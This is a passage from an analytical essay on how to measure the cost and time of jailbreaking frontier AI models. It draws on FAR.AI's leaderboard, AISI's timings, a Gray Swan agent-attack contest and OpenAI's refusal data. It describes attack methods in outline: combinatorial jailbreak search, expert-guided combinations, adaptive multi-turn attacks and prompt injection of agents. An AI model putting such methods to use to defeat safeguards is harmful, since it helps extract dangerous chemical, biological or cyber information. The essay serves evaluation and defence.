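FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public attempt to put a price on jailbreaks. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, as well as three older models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3). They ran the tests through the companies' APIs in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

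The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tried 1,500. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red teamer chose the other 500 based on what tends to work, without tailoring them to any model.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical and didn't state a purpose, and half were openly malicious. Without a jailbreak, the four newest models refused nearly all of them, even when the team asked ten times. Grok 4.5 was the main exception, answering 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once.

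A response counted as a success only if, according to automated checks, it complied in detail, addressed the original request and covered at least half of the harmful points in a rubric. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain (54 of 72), even if it failed in other domains.

To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these went on to all 72. Even the first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, which would have taken a person 1,000 hours at one attempt a minute.

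### Random search and expert guidance

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

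Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Skill therefore still matters a great deal when software sends the combinations. Adam Gleave suggests in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, that people are better than automated search at recognizing a pattern that will work widely.

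The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively. In the two vulnerable models, both kinds nearly always did best in the same domains. The 385 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 also share many building blocks, so they don't exploit 385 separate flaws, and one fix might stop many of them.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5's biological safeguards, and FAR.AI lists none for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, misleadingly states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report supports the narrower claim that $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that worked reliably in at least one domain.

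Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, like their successors, had no universal jailbreaks, so the leaderboard can't show whether the newer models are harder to break. SpaceXAI's models failed often enough to compare. With expert guidance, the search found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

Grok also got weaker before it got stronger on a separate index from the security company F5 Labs. Its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gives Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3, while Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01. The newer Grok 4.7 High scores 93.31 on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. FAR.AI's July price for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to the price of jailbreaking the models SpaceXAI sells now.

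### What the dollar figures count

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on queries to each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages cover only the random search, so they exclude the expert's time.

Finding a jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Grok 4.5, mostly because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok. The same search also cost more to run on Gemini, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

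The average cost over dozens of jailbreaks also differs somewhat from what an attacker would pay for the first one, so Timm and colleagues built a second cost model. In it, an attacker tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. The estimated cost is higher when the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because a search is less likely to find one idea repeated many times than any of many different ideas.

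The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method. For cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, while the second model gives $206. If the attacker skips the quick screening and tests every combination in full, the cost rises to $954. The ranking of the AI models stays the same under all the settings FAR.AI tried, so it is more reliable than any of the prices.

### Where the $14,000 comes from

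FAR.AI cannot calculate an average for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it would have to divide by zero, so it uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a fraction *p* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that *n* random combinations include none of them is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* failures in a row, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*.

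With 1,000 failures, that means at most three jailbreaks per thousand combinations, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average to find one. To turn this into a dollar cost, FAR.AI puts three successes into its second cost model instead of the zero it observed, which gives about $14,200.

This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. It applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations, since otherwise this search would never find one. The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten times as many failures would have raised it roughly tenfold, even with the same models.

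FAR.AI gives the same bound of $14,200 for every domain of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the biological safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this figure can't be used to rank them. The advertised gap of more than a hundredfold compares this bound with a simple average. With the second cost model applied to both sides, the strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

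### What the search left out

FAR.AI tested only fixed messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them across so many requests would cost too much. The bound therefore doesn't apply to adaptive attacks, and AISI did find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break open-weight models, which the leaderboard doesn't yet include.

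Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) offers separate evidence that tests using short exchanges are a poor guide to how models handle long ones. Success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks differed by up to 55 percentage points, with the largest gap on Gemini 3 Pro. A model's rank on FAR.AI's leaderboard may therefore not hold for attackers who keep a conversation going.

The automated marking probably missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's red teamers marked 600 responses by hand and, after rechecking the disagreements, found that the software had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. In biology it missed a third of successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The biology estimate rests on only 60 successful responses, and the miss rate can't have been that high for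 every jailbreak, since some did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. Even so, the failure to find biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of their resistance than it appears.

This problem is less likely to affect the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand-marked sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among them.

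Timm and colleagues also list limits to their results. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help a real attacker. Outside experts disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives requests, which could have legitimate uses. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor" and cautions that it does not certify models as safe.

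### The developers' own searches

Developers run much larger searches than FAR.AI's. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost more than $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol normally completes 83.6% of the tasks. With the jailbreak, it completed 83.0% when blocking was turned off and 10.0% when the safeguards were on. The attack could therefore get the model to cooperate with little loss of ability, but the other safeguards usually stopped the model before it finished a task. After OpenAI strengthened those safeguards, the success rate of this one attack dropped to zero.

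OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6, but the two figures may not be comparable. The GPT-6 Astra figure leaves out the attackers' own computing. The GPT-5.6 figure is a total for several kinds of search, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it includes the attackers' computing.

OpenAI says that newer automated attackers such as GPT-Red find more for the same amount of computing, so 200,000 GPU-hours in September could have been a harder test than 200,000 in July. OpenAI hasn't published how much more efficient the newer attackers are or the total GPU-hours for Astra, so we can't conclude from GPU-hours that Astra received more testing than GPT-5.6.

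## Comparing the figures: single trials, changed conditions and models nobody broke

Most published timings come from a single attempt, so luck can account for a lot of the difference between a model that took seven hours to break and one that took ten minutes. Judging whether the first model was harder to break requires knowing how much the two times would vary if the testers started again, and whether both tests measured the same thing.

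### How much luck is in one timing

A red teamer tries one idea after another, and the one that works may come up in the first hour or the twentieth. The simplest assumption is that the chance of success in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted, as with rolling a die until it shows a six. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution, which has a wide spread. If a model takes ten hours to break on average, about one search in ten will succeed within an hour, and one in ten will last more than 23 hours.

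In the best-known comparison, from AISI's trends report, one system took ten minutes to jailbreak and another took just over seven hours, an observed ratio of about 42. We want to know the true ratio, which is the ratio between the average times over many repeated searches.

If both times are exponentially distributed, the observed ratio divided by the true ratio follows the F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds any value *x* is 1/(1 + *x*), so it has a 2.5% chance of being above 39 and, by symmetry, a 2.5% chance of being below 1/39. With an observed ratio of 42, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39, or about 1.1, to 42 × 39, or about 1,600.

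The later system was probably harder to break, but it could have been anywhere from slightly harder to a thousand times harder. If the two had been equally hard to break, nearly 5% of such comparisons would still have shown a gap this large in either direction.

More timings would narrow the interval quickly. The table assumes that the average times still differed by a factor of 42.

| Timings per system | 95% interval for the true ratio |
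|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 7 to 240 |
| 5 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 17 to 100 |

Each repeat measurement of how long a jailbreak takes needs a new tester, because someone who has already broken a system knows how to do it again. This makes repeats expensive, and the more testers who know a jailbreak, the harder it is to keep secret.

Under this model, two single timings have to differ by a factor of more than 39 before the 95% interval for their ratio excludes 1, and few published pairs do. Davies also reported about five hours for one kind of harmful request and ten minutes for another on the same model, and about five hours for one company's latest model and 30 minutes for another's. If each figure is a single timing, neither gap is large enough to establish a difference. The six hours that AISI needed for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for its unnamed 2025 system can't be ranked, since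 the interval for their ratio runs from about 0.03 to 45.

A much smaller difference can be better established if it rests on more trials. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. The ratio is only 3.5, but its 95% interval is roughly 2 to 6. Grok 4.5 was clearly the easier target for these combinations, though the interval doesn't apply to attacks built from other techniques.

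### When the waiting-time model doesn't fit

The exponential model suits random search by software, and Timm and colleagues use a version of it in their cost calculation. The model is a poor fit for AISI's ten-minute result because the tester was applying a public attack that the team already knew.

If that time had been exponentially distributed with an average of ten minutes, one attempt in 40 would have taken less than 15 seconds and another one in 40 more than 37 minutes. Applying a known method is probably more predictable than that. If it always takes ten minutes, only the seven-hour search was subject to luck, and its true average lies between about 1.9 and 277 hours. The interval for the ratio then becomes 11 to about 1,700.

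The lower end looks far better for the later system, but the ratio now compares reusing an attack with discovering one.

Two equally well-built systems could easily produce a gap like this. If each has an even chance of being vulnerable to a published attack on the day of the test, then half the time exactly one will be vulnerable, and testers will break that one in minutes and the other in hours. The gap would then reflect which company happened to have patched in time, not whose system takes longer to break with a new attack.

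AISI could have separated the two by timing a search for a new attack on the earlier system, with known attacks ruled out, but it has published no such timing.

Searches for new attacks don't fit the exponential model perfectly either. Testers learn as they go, so their chance of success may rise with time. A complex attack may also need several discoveries, one after another. AISI, for example, first got single answers from Claude Fable 5 and later got some agentic work. The total time for several steps varies less, relative to its average, than the time for one. If both of AISI's attacks in the 40-fold comparison had needed three equally hard steps, the interval would have been 7 to 240, the same as for three separate timings.

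On the other hand, good testers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success may fall once those have failed. Then times vary more than the exponential model predicts, and the interval should be wider. A single timing can't show which effect is stronger, so the range from 1.1 to 1,600 is best treated as a rough indication of how little one trial per system can establish.

### Tests that ended without a break

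Censored results still give a lower bound on the average time to a break. The rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its combinations, also applies to time. After *H* hours without a break, testers can be 95% confident that the average rate is at most about 3/*H* breaks per hour, and so that a break takes at least about *H*/3 hours on average.

The table applies the rule to searches that found no universal jailbreak by the standard their organisers used.

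| Search | Hours without a break | Average hours per break, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty on Anthropic's 2024 prototype | 4,720 (estimated) | 1,600 |
| Bounty on Claude Fable 5 | Over 1,000 | 330 |
| FAR.AI on GPT-5 | 80 | 27 |
| Trajectory Labs on Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 25 |
| FAR.AI on ChatGPT Agent | 40 | 13 |
| Four private organisations on GPT-6 Astra | Not published | Cannot be calculated |

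Like FAR.AI's dollar figure, these lower bounds would rise with a longer search even if the models stayed the same.

The gap between the 1,600 hours calculated for the 2024 prototype and AISI's six or seven hours may be much smaller than it looks, because the calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a break, whoever worked it. Skill varies widely in a crowd. In Anthropic's public demonstration the following February, only about 1% of the people who passed the first level passed the last. If just 1% of the 4,720 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the useful search lasted 47 hours, and the bound falls to one break per 16 hours. The true share is unknown, so the crowd's failure to find a universal jailbreak is compatible with a skilled team needing only a couple of working days.

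The total is an estimate. Using the lower end of its range, 3,242 hours, would reduce the bound from 1,600 hours to about 1,100, but the bound depends far more on whose hours are counted.

Comparing a break with a null result is also less decisive than it looks. AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, while Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. If the two models were equally hard to break and the two teams equally good, the second search would still last at least 12 times as long as the first in about one comparison in 13 (8%). The gap is therefore some evidence that Fable 5.1 is harder to break, but it falls short of the usual 5% standard even before allowing for the different teams, tasks and access.

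Repeated breaks are more useful than a single one for estimating the average time to a jailbreak. A single break after eight hours is compatible with an average anywhere from 2 to 316 hours, while three independent breaks with a mean time of eight hours would narrow that to between 3 and 39. AISI broke GPT-5.6 more than once, but OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks were often developed "within hours", so readers can't do this calculation with the real times. Even with those times, the result would be approximate because OpenAI changed the system between rounds.

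### What changes between generations

Even a precisely measured time to a jailbreak depends on both how hard the system is to break and how fast the team works. As a rough model, the time equals difficulty divided by speed. If AISI's team worked five times as fast on GPT-5.5 in 2026 as it had on the system that took seven hours, then six hours on GPT-5.5 would mean that GPT-5.5 was about four times as hard to break. If the team's speed hadn't changed, the two systems would be about equally hard. There is no published measurement of the team's speed.

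There are good reasons to think that testers now get more done in an hour. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts after it had refused a request. A tester can therefore make thousands of attempts in an hour. The automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026 and the private firms' growing experience with OpenAI's models are further reasons to think so.

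The testers' access also changed. OpenAI says the help it gave AISI in 2025 included models with certain protections removed, while its account of the GPT-5.6 tests mentions live classifier labels instead. These could save time in different ways, so it isn't clear which year's testers had the advantage.

The subject of the tests has also moved from biology to hacking, where testers often want a jailbreak that lasts through a long task.

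Severity ratings have a similar problem because they depend on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates its draft scale with a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would rate as severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. A fall in severity ratings over several years could therefore mean that public tools had caught up, even if the safeguards were no better.

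Developers repair systems during a test, so readers can't compare one jailbreak time with another unless the developer says which round of testing it comes from and whether timing restarted after a repair.

The best remedy is to retest the old and new models together. OpenAI does this for its scores on disallowed content. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it uses recent versions of earlier models for comparison and warns that scores from outside the table generally aren't comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. AISI has not published such a retest of the two systems in its 40-fold comparison. It would have to give both systems to new testers with the same tools. Some would need to start with the older system and others with the newer, because what they learned from the first would help them with the second.

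FAR.AI's leaderboard meets part of this standard, since FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model within a few weeks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that companies usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with competitors' models.

Running a fixed collection of old attacks on each new model takes less work, but it tends to exaggerate progress. Companies patch well-known attacks, and Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public methods they used because they expected exact copies to be less effective. A new model may block every attack in the collection but still be vulnerable to slight variations.

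Incomplete testing can exaggerate progress further. 0DIN counted far fewer working jailbreaks for Fable 5 than for Claude Opus 4.8, but Hall says the Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. Some of the drop may therefore come from the shorter test, though it is impossible to tell how much without knowing how many attacks 0DIN had tried by then.

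### Which results become public

The 95% interval for AISI's pair assumes that AISI would have published those two timings whatever they turned out to be, but AISI doesn't say how it chose them. If it had timed six equally hard systems and published only the shortest and longest times, luck alone would produce a gap of 42 times or more in about 27% of such sets, compared with under 5% for two systems chosen in advance. In half of those cases, the system that took longer to break would also be the newer one.

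AISI attributes the gap to identifiable improvements in safeguards, and Davies, who knows about the unpublished tests, also regarded the progress as real. Their judgement is probably better evidence than the ratio, but outsiders can't check it.

Developers have more freedom over what to publish. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house. If a company had five independent timings from equally skilled teams and published only the longest, the published figure would on average be 2.3 times the true average. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a reader who sees one result can't tell whether it was the only one.

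A company can also change the kind of result it publishes. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported the hours that AISI needed. For Astra, it published a refusal rate but no hours from outside experts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison is useful because both models were reported on the same tests. It can't be converted into hours, though, because a tester who meets a refusal will try something else, and the refusal rate doesn't show how long it would take to find an approach that works every time.

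Outside evaluators may need a company's permission to publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was under a non-disclosure agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. This wasn't a jailbreak test, and METR doesn't say that OpenAI made it remove any findings. Still, if private red teams work under similar terms, a reader can't assume that an unfavourable result would have been published.

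These gaps in publication don't all favour the companies. OpenAI published AISI's successful jailbreak of GPT-5.6 in the model's system card, along with AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow. A result could also be missing because nobody ran the test or because testers hadn't finished it by launch.

### From every tested system to every system

AISI found that it had jailbroken every system it tested by the end of 2025, which is often taken to mean that every AI system can be jailbroken. The evidence for that broader claim is strong, but its strength depends partly on how many systems AISI tested, which AISI hasn't published.

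If AISI had broken six out of six randomly chosen systems, it could be 95% confident that its methods would break at least 61% of all such systems. With 30 out of 30, the figure would be 90%. Neither result would rule out a minority of systems that AISI couldn't break.

AISI mainly tested leading systems from companies willing to cooperate, rather than a random sample. These probably included some of the best defended systems, so a poorly protected product that AISI never tested is unlikely to be an exception. But many of the systems came from the same few companies and presumably shared safeguards, so breaking three successive versions of one product is weaker evidence than breaking three unrelated products. The record also can't show what will happen to a future system with a new kind of protection.

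AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 extend the record. Its partial jailbreak of Fable 5 may also extend it, depending on whether "universal" includes long tasks.

A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose a model can produce harmful content and each attempt has a fixed chance *p* of getting it past the safeguards. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows if *p* is greater than zero. It appears to be, because no classifier in use catches everything.

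Each assumption can fail. A model that never learned the dangerous material can't produce it. A system that refuses every request can't be jailbroken either, but it wouldn't be useful. More realistically, the developer may close the attacker's account or fix the weakness before the attacker has made enough attempts. The attempts may not be independent, because a thousand variations of a bad idea can all fail for the same reason. One success also isn't a universal jailbreak, which has to keep working on other requests.

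The argument also doesn't establish how much effort a break takes. If *p* is one in a million, an attacker needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A break that is certain in principle can still be impractical for nearly everyone. OpenAI's expectation that every model has some universal jailbreaks is therefore compatible with its aim of making them hard to find.

No failed search, however long, can refute the claim that every system can be broken eventually, because a better team with another month might have succeeded. The claim becomes testable once it specifies a team and a time limit, such as "AISI's experts can break any current system within two weeks". AISI hasn't published the longest time it has needed, so even that version can't be checked against its record.

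None of the null results for Fable 5.1 and Astra came from AISI, so they don't change AISI's record. If AISI found nothing after several weeks on Astra with the access it had for GPT-5.6, that would be the first strong counterexample.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, broken and unbroken

Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol available in July 2026 appear to conflict. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques and found none. Both can be correct because the tests differed in nearly every respect.

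| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Developed for this system over several rounds | 1,500 fixed combinations, the same for every model |
| Access | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | API, with no inside view |
| Subject of the result | Cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber |
| System tested | Successive versions before launch | Version available through the API |
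| Standard for "universal" | Number of requests not published | At least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None found |

AISI's jailbreaks may not be among FAR.AI's possible combinations. OpenAI had also worked to block the particular jailbreaks AISI reported before it launched the product, so those jailbreaks might have failed in July even if FAR.AI had known about them.

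AISI's confirmed jailbreak proves that a universal jailbreak existed for the version it attacked, whereas FAR.AI's 1,500 failures only limit how common such jailbreaks could be among the combinations it sampled. But FAR.AI's test is more relevant to whether a low-skilled attacker could break the product with public methods, because such an attacker would have neither AISI's expertise nor its view of the classifiers.

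FAR.AI also held some attacks back, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so "unbroken" on the leaderboard means unbroken by this set of attacks.

GPT-5.5 has the same pair of results, and there too OpenAI had updated the safeguards between AISI's test and the launch.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests why fixed and adaptive attacks can produce such different results. It tested both models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models checked each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most of the attacks and blocked nearly all of those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. These were successes on individual requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks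 for either model.

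## Why some models take longer to break than others

A model might take longer to jailbreak because it is better at recognising what an attacker wants, or because its developer has spent more on defending it. If capability is the reason, each generation should be harder to break even if its developer does nothing extra. If spending is the reason, resistance will differ between companies and between topics, and it can fall from one version to the next.

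AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. It had no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better. By December 2025, Davies had also seen no evidence that being smarter was the main reason models had become harder to break. He recalls that when he was new to jailbreaking, people thought slightly smarter models might understand a situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them. That was a reasonable guess, since many jailbreaks disguise a request and a more perceptive model should see through more disguises.

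AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve as well. For example, a small monitoring model can't check a conversation in a language that only the larger model understands.

### The agent competition

AISI's finding is based on data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 leading models from eight companies, without knowing which model they were facing. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule that the attacker had to make the agent break. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant that had access to its user's age, 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. The agents' tools were simulated, so they could not do real damage.

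Participants competed for $171,800, with prizes for the number of breaks, speed and being first. Automated judges marked the attempts, and AISI's experts reviewed appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model repeatedly.

The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. They regraded the successful attempts with a stricter judge, kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. A single attack made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models.

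AISI compared each model's average resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.097.

### What an R² of 0.097 can show

R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another. It runs from 0, when the line has no predictive value, to 1, when every point lies on it. An R² of 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, means that GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. The other 90% comes from other factors, including differences in defences and chance.

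Nineteen models is a small sample. If AISI's calculation used all of them, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. Capability would account for 45% of the variation if the correlation were 0.67, and for none if it were zero, which is also within the interval. Models from one company often share training methods, so these aren't 19 independent cases, and the true uncertainty is wider. The result is good evidence against the idea that capability largely determines resistance, but much weaker evidence that capability doesn't help at all.

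Pooling models with different defences can also hide a real effect. Suppose company A spends heavily on defence and company B doesn't. A's two models score 50% and 60% on the science questions and block 80% and 90% of attacks. B's two models score 70% and 80% and block 60% and 70%. Within each company, the more capable model blocks ten percentage points more of the attacks, yet a line fitted to all four points slopes downwards.

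The bias could also go the other way. The companies with the most capable models tend to have the most money for safety work, so some of the small positive trend that AISI found may be due to that spending. To separate the effects of capability and safety training, researchers would need models that differ in only one of them.

The competition allows a few rough comparisons between models' capability and their resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and much better on capability tests, but it was not proportionately better at resisting attacks. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable, yet attacks succeeded at substantially different rates. The second comparison is flawed because o4-mini wasn't in the competition, so nobody wrote any of the attacks for it.

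Attacks that worked on one model also tended to work on others from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is consistent with the idea that resistance depends on how a company trains its models, although models from one company have other things in common too.

The competition is also an imperfect guide to jailbreak times. Many of its attacks were indirect prompt injections, which succeeded in 27.1% of sessions. Only the attacks typed directly into the chat, which succeeded in 5.7%, resemble jailbreaks. The benchmark also measures how often existing attacks work, not how long an expert takes to find a new one, so a model could block most of the 4,700 attacks and still be jailbroken by a specialist within a few hours.

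### Topic, provider and access

AISI's timings from the same period are more direct evidence, because some of them compare different requests to the same model. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability can't explain that difference. Davies attributes it to companies' deliberate investment in defending a narrow set of dangerous subjects. A biological classifier isn't designed to catch scam emails, so an attacker who wants them only has to get past the model's own refusals.

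Luck could explain some of the gap between two single timings, but AISI says it has often found models much easier to jailbreak outside biology. One reason it gives is that some dangerous subjects have few harmless uses, so a developer can block them broadly without annoying many customers. Hacking is harder to block this way because defenders ask many of the same questions as criminals. Biology safeguards could therefore take longer to break even if a company spent the same amount on both subjects.

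The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. It usually attributed the difference to how much effort the company had put into its defences and which products it had chosen to protect best. One company's products can therefore differ in how hard they are to break. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that companies still differed widely in July 2026.

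Open-weight models lose most of their defences once users download them. AISI's attack times for these models were very short, similar to those for closed models from companies with weak defences. The summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

Removing certain harmful material from the training data is one defence that remains in place after someone downloads a model. AISI mentions early evidence that developers can do this so that the model never learns the material but keeps its harmless abilities. AISI considers it unclear how precise or effective this is in practice.

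With closed models too, what users can get depends heavily on their access, not just on the model's ability. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a vulnerability. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% in Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted security professionals. Using Daybreak Blue this way is permitted and involves no jailbreak.

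A contest in September 2025 suggests that combining several defences slows attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the ten-day contest, in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but about 34% solved the last. Simple guardrails stopped almost nobody, and most players who got stuck were facing defences with several steps. Some of the drop presumably came from players who lost interest or ran out of time.

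### GPT-6 Astra's refusals

The best evidence that a model itself can become much harder to jailbreak appeared in September 2026. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against several of its models with the classifiers and other outside safeguards switched off. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biological attacks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused.

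| Type of attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The older models scored low partly because automated attackers such as GPT-Red wrote the test prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Such prompts can fail on a newer model even if an expert could jailbreak both models equally fast. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent how they handle real traffic. On OpenAI's regular test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safe responses and Astra scored 99.8%.

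Astra might also have merely learned to recognise the attacks it saw in training. To check, OpenAI had half the prompts written by an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. It doesn't publish separate scores for the two halves, but Astra failed on only 2.7% of the high-risk biological prompts overall. Even if every failure was in the unfamiliar half, Astra still refused 94.6% of that half. By the same reasoning, it refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar cyber attacks.

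So the training did carry over to at least one new attacker, though it is harder to say how different that attacker was from the ones used in training. OpenAI also ran a second test with attackers that hold a conversation and change strategy in response to the model's answers. It describes these attackers as quite different from those in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This test avoids the problem of using attacks fitted to a different model, because the attackers adapt to whichever model they face.

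A model can also score well on such tests by refusing everything, but Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biological requests, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These refusal rates still can't be converted into hours, and OpenAI's own red teamers did find new jailbreaks of Astra.

### Reasoning, training and classifiers

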